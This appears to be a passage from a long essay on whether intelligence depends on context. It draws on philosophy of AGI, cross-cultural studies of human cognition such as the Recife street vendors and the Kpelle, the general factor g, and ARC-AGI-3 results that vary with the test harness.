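François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, had made a similar argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI makes itself smarter at an ever faster rate. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*: "Intelligence is situational — there is no such thing as general intelligence." Chollet sees the brain as one piece of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the environment is currently the bottleneck, in which case a better brain would not achieve much more by itself.

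This claim is about what limits intelligence, and it can be true even if intelligence belongs to the agent alone. Traffic limits how fast a sports car can cross a city, but the car still has a more powerful engine than a van.

A forum reply to Chollet, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that relatively general reasoners can exist even though none could cope with a completely random universe. The relevant question is whether a machine would outperform us in our universe. Our universe is also a context, but we don't need to specify it because every agent we will ever compare shares it.

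### Making intelligence depend on who is watching

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further than Barack and Jaegle by proposing that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations. They propose that we see it when something reaches a goal in a way we didn't expect. Some jumping spiders, for example, can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even after losing sight of the prey. This surprises people who thought spiders couldn't use a mental map, although the spiders were doing it all along. Once we can explain and predict such behaviour, it no longer surprises us and we stop calling it intelligent, which is also how Desmond and Haslam explain the AI effect. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which exists only for someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the rain.

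In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, the mathematician Frosini (2008) gives a formal definition of intelligence that includes an observer. The setting is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. At each step, the observer reports an entity's state, or its absence, and the state of its environment. The entity's intelligence is the number of steps it survives after the observer first detects it. In one example, a small moving pattern called a glider is present for 15 steps before it hits a block, so its intelligence is 14.

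This seems to make a sequoia more intelligent than a man, because the tree lives longer. Frosini replies that we should choose a model in which the dangers are what people regard as problems, just as we judge a chess player by her moves rather than her metabolism.

Frosini also proves that an observer with limited powers will see any sufficiently intelligent entity as contradictory. Suppose the observer can distinguish three states of the entity (counting absence as one) and four of its environment, which makes 12 combinations. If the entity has an intelligence above 12, some combination must occur twice. If everything then happened as it did the first time, the entity would repeat the same loop forever. So if it eventually dies and its environment is predictable, it must at some point react differently to what looks like the same situation. An observer who could see more detail might find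 a good reason for the difference.

Frosini's observer can be a program without opinions or feelings, such as the referee in a contest between virtual robots. Choosing the observer fixes the score, just as choosing a reference machine fixes Legg and Hutter's score. Desmond and Haslam's view is more subjective because it depends on people's expectations, which can change, so a spider can gain intelligence and lose it again on their view without behaving any differently.

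Desmond and Haslam's conclusion requires the premise that a thing's intelligence depends only on how it strikes somebody. Barack and Jaegle don't need that premise. Otto reaches the museum whether or not anyone is watching, and they deny that their view makes intelligence subjective. Desmond and Haslam's main evidence is that our judgements change as our surprise fades, but our judgements would also change if we were correcting a mistake about what a task required. Surprise also doesn't seem necessary for judging someone intelligent, since a mother who has come to expect excellent exam results from her daughter doesn't think the girl has become less intelligent.

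Their account of how we came to look for intelligence also counts against the premise. They think our ancestors benefited from noticing which of their neighbours knew how to survive leopards, but copying those neighbours would have helped only if the neighbours really had that knowledge.

Desmond and Haslam also argue, without relying on the premise, that certain skills nearly always come together in people, so someone who speaks fluently can very probably also plan dinner. We can't assume that skills come together in the same way in a sea otter that uses tools or a chatbot that talks well.

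### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

If every agent's abilities depend on its context, so do ours, and human intelligence may not be general either. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued this in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (15 December 2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the main remarks. LeCun said "general intelligence" is really a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." For example, he said we "suck" at chess because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

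Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but still called brains "extremely general". He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

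LeCun had explained his reasons more fully in an earlier interview with Lex Fridman, *Yann LeCun* (AI Podcast). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines cutting them in infancy and reconnecting them at random. He says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the image would now arrive far apart. By contrast, a program that treats all its inputs alike would learn as well from pictures scrambled this way as from normal ones. So human vision seems to be specialised for a world in which nearby points tend to belong to the same thing.

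He also argues by counting possible detectors, each of which answers yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. With two fibres there are four patterns and 16 possible detectors. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible detectors, and our brains could implement only a tiny fraction of them. But the same is true of every computer anyone could build, because most of these detectors are too complicated to store. So the argument shows that nothing physical is universal, which does not weaken Hassabis's position. Fridman replied that LeCun had an argument against the word "general", and that the brain still seems impressively able to adjust.

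Hassabis's theoretical standard has a different weakness. It is too easy to meet, since an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any learning program. A person can also carry out any computation, but only with an endless supply of paper, and the paper is part of the context. Barack and Jaegle could therefore say that this generality belongs to the person and the paper together. A better reason to call people general is the huge variety of things they have actually learned to do.

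The two men disagreed less about how capable the machines were. Fortune reported from Davos in January 2026 that both doubted large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" it.

LeCun and three co-authors then replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They say Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards.

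Here "good", like "tall", depends on the comparison. Carlsen is good compared with people and bad compared with the best programs, but he and the programs can play one another, and the results put them all on one scale. The example therefore supports the view that standards are relative, but not incommensurability.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system picks up new skills, since nobody could finish testing skills one by one. That measure fits a remark LeCun uses to argue that current language models aren't intelligent. The Decoder quotes it as a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't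 know."

The new definition still depends on context. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful and leave that debate to others. Measuring speed also requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights. They object to calling the human range of tasks general, but they still require a system to be able to surpass humans on all of it.

### How much of the thesis stands

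Barack and Jaegle's argument shows that a claim about intelligence is incomplete until we know which tasks and conditions it covers, apart from those that everyone shares. The examples of Otto and the others give us no good reason to count the street grid as part of what is intelligent. If one agent is ahead of another on all the tasks, it is more intelligent whichever tasks we choose, but if their ranking changes from one reasonable set of tasks to another, there is no fact about which is more intelligent before we choose.

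The concept of AGI is therefore incoherent only if "general" means good at every possible task in every possible context, and neither Goertzel nor Hassabis uses it that way. "This system can do anything that an educated adult can do at a computer" is a qualified claim that people can test.

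## How people's test results change with setting and culture

Psychologists have tested people in more than one setting and found that many of them fail on paper at things they do well every day. They have also found, in rich and poor countries alike, that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Both findings can be true of the same people, but those who think intelligence is relative to context cite the failures, and their opponents cite the correlations.

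### Sums at the stall and on paper

*Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied five street vendors aged 9 to 15 in Recife, Brazil. An interviewer posed as a customer and asked what various purchases would cost and how much change to expect. Later the same children did written sums and word problems, using numbers and operations from sales they had calculated correctly. They solved 98% of the 63 problems at the stall, 74% of the word problems and 37% of the sums.

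A 12-year-old who sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each had to work out the price of four. At the stall, he started from the price of three, 105, and added 35 to get 140. On paper, he multiplied 35 by 4, but added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote 200.

Five children is a tiny sample. Retesting them on sums they had already solved, some perhaps by luck, could also exaggerate the drop in their scores. But luck can't explain much of the drop, because they had got nearly everything right at the stall. A better objection is that the two tests measured different things. The boy could multiply by repeated addition, but he had not mastered the written method he tried to use on paper.

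*The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* gives evidence against the idea that the vendors had just memorised their prices, because many of the children in that study could also work out hypothetical sales of goods they didn't sell. The published version of this research, by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), compared 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi with 471 pupils from nearby schools who had never sold anything. The pupils did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. So the ranking of real groups can reverse when the task changes, as Barack and Jaegle supposed of Fred and George. School doesn't seem to help much with the maths of selling either. In Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988), candy sellers who had been to school used only limited parts of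 what they had learned there.

### Sorting and remembering among the Kpelle

A famous example of how the wording of a question can change people's answers comes from research by Michael Cole and colleagues with the Kpelle, a people of Liberia who mostly grow rice. *How Would a Fool Do It?* (Shields, 2008) discusses Malcolm Gladwell's New Yorker account of the research. The researchers asked Kpelle participants to sort food, tools, containers and clothing into groups. The participants put a potato with a knife, because a knife cuts potatoes, and said a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the Kpelle participants put the food in one pile and the tools in another.

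If this account is right, the Kpelle could already sort by category but thought it was silly to do so. The account is an anecdote, with no count of how many people answered this way, so the experiments with numbers are better evidence.

*Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes a study in which Sylvia Scribner asked Kpelle people to sort 25 familiar objects that belonged to five categories, such as hunting equipment and clothes. High-school students nearly always sorted them by category. So did most of the adults who had paid jobs or lived in a village on a road, although none of them could read. Farmers who lived five hours from the nearest road sorted by category much less often. Asked for their reasons, 70% of these farmers gave answers that had nothing to do with the objects, such as that they liked them this way. Sorting by category therefore seems to depend on experience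 of towns and trade as well as on school.

Results also depend on the test materials. Irwin and McLaughlin asked rice farmers from the Mano, another Liberian people, to find more than one way to sort cards showing triangles and squares. Farmers who couldn't read did worse at this than schoolchildren. But when the farmers sorted bowls of rice, which differed in bowl size, type of rice and whether the rice was polished, they did about as well as the schoolchildren had done with the cards.

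*The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) reports a long series of memory experiments. The researchers first asked Kpelle elders what kinds of things there are, to make sure that the test categories matched the ones Kpelle speakers use. They then read out 20 words from four categories (food, clothing, tools and utensils), asked the listener to repeat as many as possible, and did this five times. In the first experiment, Kpelle participants recalled 7.0 words on average after the first reading and only 8.8 after the fifth, and they didn't group the words by category. American college students recalled nearly all the words by the second reading.

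To find out why, the researchers offered some adults up to 60 cents for 20 minutes' work, when 75 cents was a good wage for a day, but the adults recalled no more than before. Telling schoolchildren the names of the categories didn't help either. Asking for one category at a time did help, as in "Tell me all the tools I named." Ten schoolchildren asked in this way recalled 16.6 words at the first attempt. At the fifth attempt they could answer in any order, without prompts, and still recalled 15.4, against an average of 12.9 in the other groups. Scribner (1974) reports in *Developmental Aspects of Categorized West Africa* that Cole's team also used cues to get adults who couldn't read to group more words by category.

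One of Cole and colleagues' most promising results did not replicate. In a small trial, children remembered objects better when the experimenter held each category over its own chair. When the team repeated this with a new experimenter in a different part of Kpelle country, people recalled 17 or 18 of the 20 objects under every condition, even with only one chair. The team found that the effect of the chairs depended heavily on how the experimenter behaved. So a score for "the Kpelle" can depend on who does the testing and in which district.

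### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. *Cultural Differences and Inferences About Psychological Processes* (Cole and Bruner, 1971) illustrates the difference with an interview by the linguist William Labov's team. An eight-year-old Black boy in the United States gave one-word answers to a friendly Black interviewer from his own neighbourhood, and by the usual standards he seemed to have hardly any language. The same interviewer later came to the boy's home with one of the boy's friends and some potato chips, lay down on the floor and started talking about taboo subjects. This time the boy joined in excitedly.

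Success is therefore much better evidence of ability than failure. If someone does something once, and not by luck, they are able to do it, but if they don't do it, they may have misunderstood the question or seen no reason to answer. But Cole and Bruner also reject the assumption that everybody has the same abilities and only needs the right test. When Gay and Cole asked people to estimate how many cups of rice were in a bowl, Kpelle farmers were more accurate than Yale students, but the students were better at judging distances. Neither result shows that one group has more ability in general.

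These studies mostly show that settings can hide abilities, which is the masking objection to Barack and Jaegle. If changing the question improves someone's answers before they have had time to learn anything, they must already have had at least part of the ability. The Kpelle schoolchildren recalled 16.6 words on their first attempt, so they had clearly stored far more than children in the other groups could produce. How much they had stored doesn't depend on which question a researcher asks.

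It is less clear that the children had the whole ability. Asking for tools and then for food supplies part of it, by giving the listener an order in which to search. American students impose such an order without help. The children could use this method after four rounds of practice, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have come up with it themselves. So remembering with prompts and remembering without them are different abilities, and a person can have one without the other.

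Cole and Bruner add that an ability may be of little use to someone who can't show it where it matters. A person might be "any man's equal" in an absolute sense and still fall short in everyday encounters. An office employer has good reason to care about how someone performs in an office, even if that person would do better elsewhere.

### Herbs and school tests in Kenya

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has argued for the stronger view that practical and academic intelligence are largely separate. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports tests of 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya. The children answered questions about the herbal medicines that villagers use against illness, and also took more conventional tests, including vocabulary and reasoning with patterns. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to score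 lower on vocabulary, and their knowledge of the medicines had no reliable correlation with their reasoning scores.

Sternberg attributes the negative correlation between children's knowledge of herbs and of words to differences in what families want them to learn. Some families expect their children to stay in the village and teach them about plants, while others put more weight on school. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for two kinds of intelligence. A child who spends all day in a classroom has less time to learn about plants, however bright she is. If every child had the same general ability to learn but they spent their time differently, we would still see the negative correlation.

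The study also tested only 85 children. In a sample that small, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, so the results can't rule out a weak positive link between knowledge of herbs and reasoning.

Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, objects that Sternberg's description of practical intelligence closely matches what mainstream psychologists already mean by general intelligence, which includes "catching on" and working out what to do. It concludes that he has to explain why the concept of general intelligence isn't enough. This is a fair demand, but similar definitions don't guarantee that ordinary tests measure the ability they describe.

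Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, in *Academic and Practical Intelligence*, found a similar split among Yup'ik teenagers in Alaska to the one among the Indian children. Those from rural villages did better on a test of local practical knowledge, including hunting and fishing, while those from a larger town did better on vocabulary and other knowledge of the kind schools teach.

### The general factor

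Two scores have a correlation of 1 if one rises exactly in step with the other, and 0 if one tends neither to rise nor to fall as the other rises. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children's marks in different school subjects were positively correlated. He proposed that the marks all depended on one common factor, which he called g.

To extract g, researchers give many people several tests and look for a single hidden number for each person that would explain the correlations between test scores. A test's *loading* is its correlation with this hidden number. If the hidden number is all that two tests have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

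Suppose vocabulary and patterns correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.48, and patterns and arithmetic at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for patterns and 0.6 for arithmetic reproduce all three figures, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for patterns and 36% for arithmetic, or about half on average.

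Three positive correlations nearly always fit some set of loadings, so researchers need more tests to check whether one factor is enough. If it is, a fourth test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with tests whose loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the measured correlations are very different, researchers allow several factors, such as a verbal one and a spatial one. They then check whether those factors correlate with one another and so have a common factor of their own.

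Most of the early evidence for g came from Western countries. *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) draws on existing data from 97 samples, with 52,340 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the samples. The other 26 had several factors, but in 23 of them those factors shared one common factor. On average, the strongest factor accounted for 46% of the differences in scores, similar to the figure in Western samples.

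This is strong evidence that people's abilities have some overall pattern. It also helps to answer how often people swap ranks, which Fred and George left open. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.5, two people picked at random will swap ranks between the tests one time in three. If we instead compare their totals on two different sets of ten such tests, they will swap only about one time in seven. So the choice of tests matters much less when there are many, provided they all correlate this strongly.

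But finding g doesn't show that the tests are fair to everyone who takes them. Suppose an unfamiliar format lowers everyone's scores in a village by 20 points. The differences between villagers' scores stay the same, and so do the correlations between tests. A researcher would still find g, but would underestimate everyone in the village. So Warne and Burningham's results are compatible with those from Recife and Liberia.

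Their survey could also include only tests that researchers had already given, and few researchers test knowledge of herbs. Finding g also doesn't establish what causes it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large random selection of them. Any two tests would then share some abilities, though there would be no ability that every test would use. Sternberg suspects that schooling causes part of the pattern.

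### Which humans, tested where?

A correlation between abilities in one group may not hold in another. There are good reasons for abilities to go together in people. A healthy childhood helps with nearly everything, we all have brains of roughly the same design, and almost all of us grow up among people who talk to us. These reasons needn't apply to a program. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any vendor in Recife but can't recognise a banknote. Desmond and Haslam were therefore right to warn that skills that occur together in people may not in a chatbot. The same problem affects any attempt to score AI models using a theory of human abilities.

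Language models might have a general factor of their own, since larger models tend to do better at most tasks. This would help us compare models with one another, but it wouldn't by itself put them on the same scale as people, because the tests could correlate quite differently with the general factor in models than in humans.

"Human-level" has no single meaning even for one skill. A program that got 60% of its sums right would do much better than the Recife vendors did on paper, but much worse than they did at the stall. Schooling makes a large difference too. Sharp and Cole asked teenagers in rural Yucatán, Mexico, to sort cards that differed in colour, shape and number into piles that were alike, without explaining what "alike" meant. Cole and Scribner report that teenagers with at most a year of school sorted the cards by one of these features 25% of the time, compared with 52% for those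 with two or three years. According to the textbook chapter *Cognition in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, most research on how people think has used participants from the United States or Europe and implicitly assumed that the results apply to everyone. A "human" score based on such participants describes people who have spent many years at school and are used to taking tests.

Someone who calls a machine human-level should therefore say which people it matches and how both took the test. We should also interpret a machine's failures as carefully as those of the Kpelle. A model that fails may lack the ability, or asking differently might reveal it. If the new question contains part of the answer, we have to decide how much credit to give the model for succeeding.

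## One AI model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An AI model's score, like a person's, depends on how it is tested. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test with two kinds of software around it. The best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The test grew out of a definition of intelligence by Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize.

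### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks. He didn't want to measure skill itself, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program may play brilliantly only because its programmers knew a lot about chess, or because it has played millions of games. On Chollet's definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less help. The definition has four main terms:

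- The *scope* is the set of tasks on which we judge the system, such as board games or everything people can learn to do.
- *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts on a task, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training.
- *Experience* is the information it gets while it learns the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the system met while learning. If a test only repeats the training examples, the difficulty is zero.

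Leaving out some detail, the formula is:

intelligence over a scope = average over its tasks of [value of the task × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Suppose two programs reach the same level at a game with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The second started with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 1, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. The first is five times as intelligent over this scope, even though both play equally well.

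This definition includes context. Chollet considers the idea of a "universal" AGI with no particular scope conceptually unsound, and he accepts that the value we give a scope is subjective. His full formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure priors and difficulty, so it needs a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does. But it accounts for Bach's complaint, because everything a model has read before the test counts against the model.

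*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems right. An old judge who is slow to learn anything new may still reason very well about the law, and most people would call her intelligent.

### From coloured grids to games without rules

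Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, to make comparisons between people and machines fair. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

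Machines improved slowly, then very quickly. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 and, in December 2024, 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but was harder for AI. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, see what changes on a 64-by-64 grid, guess how to win and apply what it has learned to harder levels. ARC Prize announced at the launch that humans scored 100% and the best AI models 0.26%.

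The score depends on how few actions the player needs. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that ARC Prize divides a human baseline for each level by the player's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 40 gets 25% for that level, and one who takes 80 gets about 6%. A player who beats the baseline can get up to 115%. *Schema* (2026) notes that later levels count for more. The final score is an average over games.

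"Humans score 100%" means that people can solve all the games and that the scale puts the human baseline at 100%. It doesn't mean that a typical person would get 100%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%, which is about what a player would get for finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline. A model that scores 60% might be below "human level" on this scale and still play better than the average person in ARC Prize's study.

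### The two scores

ARC Prize published its results for Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced the "AGI era". It used 55 semi-private games, which it keeps off the internet, and two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which decides what the model sees, what it remembers and how it acts. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

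| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More thinking made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and ARC Prize had to call the model less often. Effort mattered a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with effort set to "none", 34 points more than it got at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much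 of the adapter's advantage may come from how it keeps the game's history.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person tested. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for planning moves.

Whether this makes Astra as efficient as a person depends on what we count. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize's figures imply that a human tester spent about ten minutes on each game, which would cost $10 even at $60 an hour. So Astra needed fewer actions than most people but cost much more. The score also leaves out everything Astra learned in training, although priors and experience are half of Chollet's formula. ARC Prize makes the games unfamiliar, which limits how much training can help but doesn't measure it.

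### How two settings tripled an earlier score

OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes what they found when they looked at the model's attempts.

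The official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. Bigio and Sanders changed both settings, so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the 25 public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

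Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin notes, those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. With ARC Prize's own harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement in two months, and no adapter can explain it.

### Should every model have the same harness?

OpenAI argues that a test never measures a model alone, because someone has to choose the settings. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way, so it recommends testing them that way too. A customer who wants to know how Astra will perform at work should probably look at the adapter's score.

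According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied in July that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If every company supplies its own harness, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model rather than a better model. But a single harness may not be equally fair to every model. People disputed whether the interface ARC Prize used with OpenAI's models in July was neutral, because it was older and lacked some newer features.

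Chollet also objects to special harnesses on principle, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. He argues that ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, so an AGI shouldn't need hand-crafted help either. This is a strong argument against a harness that includes strategies for the games, because its designers would have supplied part of the answer and would deserve some of the credit. The Provider Adapter seems different, because it mostly keeps what the model itself has seen and worked out.

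The results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026 show how much the choice matters. The Standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude's higher score is its best in ARC Prize's results table, and it presumably used an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

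GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude with the adapters but lower with the Standard harness. This is a real case of the reversal in the maze and the card game, although the two-point difference with the adapters may not mean much because both scores are so close to the maximum. Both models beat Gemini 4 Argon either way, so we can rank them above it on this test without deciding which harness is right.

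Outsiders can also build a good memory for a model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had an openly available model write files during each game, recording the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and scripts it could reuse. The system ran without internet access on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and credits the result to many design and training choices, not only the files. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a paper on letting a model use code to search a complete record of its game.

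### A person with and without notes

Every score measures a model together with some software, whether that software is the Standard harness or the adapter. A model can't play anything by itself. Software has to show it the screen, pass on its moves, and keep or discard what happened before.

A woman playing one of these games under the conditions that OpenAI described in July would forget what she was thinking after each move. She would have a list of her moves with a few brief notes, and the oldest entries would disappear as the list grew. She would probably do badly, but we would blame her memory rather than her ability to work out rules. With the Standard harness that ARC Prize used for Astra, she could at least choose which notes to keep, much as Notto relies on his notebook.

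ARC Prize's roughly 500 human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after every move can't do this, so a model with the adapter seems closer to the testers' situation. It may also have an advantage over them, because it can look back at exact copies of recent screens, each with 4,096 cells, which no ordinary person can remember so precisely. With pencil and paper, the testers might have needed fewer actions, and Astra might then have beaten the median on fewer than 96% of levels.

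The adapter's results are good evidence that Astra can work out the games, because nobody gave it the rules. To that extent, the Standard harness hides an ability. But it also tests the ability to choose what to write down before everything else is lost from memory, and Claude Fable 5.2 may be better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra. This skill is useful for any system whose work lasts longer than its memory, as it is for a nurse writing notes for the next shift.

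Barack and Jaegle might count the harness as part of what is intelligent. Even if we don't, a score is incomplete unless we know which harness was used. ARC Prize now takes roughly this view. It says that the two harnesses are used to answer different questions, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that scoring so high on the test that there was little left to improve would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra reached such a score, ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It explained that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

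While models were failing, ARC Prize said that we did not have AGI as long as a gap with human learning remained, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. Counting a low score against AGI without treating a high score as proof of it is consistent, though it can look like a double standard. If AGI must be able to learn *any* skill a human can, one skill it can't learn is enough to rule it out, while success at one kind of game leaves thousands of other skills untested.

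The history of the series supports this caution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The third score casts doubt on treating the first two as proof of general learning ability. The harness accounts for part of the low score, but Sol got only 38.3% on the public games even with the settings OpenAI preferred.

Critics could still suspect ARC Prize of moving the goalposts whenever a machine scores well, though the dates partly weaken that suspicion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's success on the first test and announced plans for ARC-AGI-2 in the same post. In March 2026, when models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize already planned yearly releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). New tests also make sense because old ones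 become less informative as systems are trained for them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic, and o3 had trained on the public puzzles. In Chollet's terms, such practice adds to a system's priors, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

The way ARC Prize chooses its tests is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the scores as distance from AGI. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, told the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025 that the method is to look for problems that people can solve and AI can't. Each new test will therefore start with low scores for AI, however capable AI has become. The 0.26% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 showed that models couldn't do something people could, but it didn't mean they were 0.26% of the way to human ability. The method works only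 until people look hard for such problems and find none.

That end point makes sense only if ordinary people can solve each new test. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize is also considering how to test "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Members of the public could do its first three tests without training, but most people have never made a scientific discovery, and nobody has redesigned their own brain. If AI fails a test that most people would also fail, it could still match ordinary people at everything they can learn. The phrase "any skill a human can" leaves unclear whether AI has to match a typical person or the best person in every field.

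## Chess and the Turing test after machines passed them

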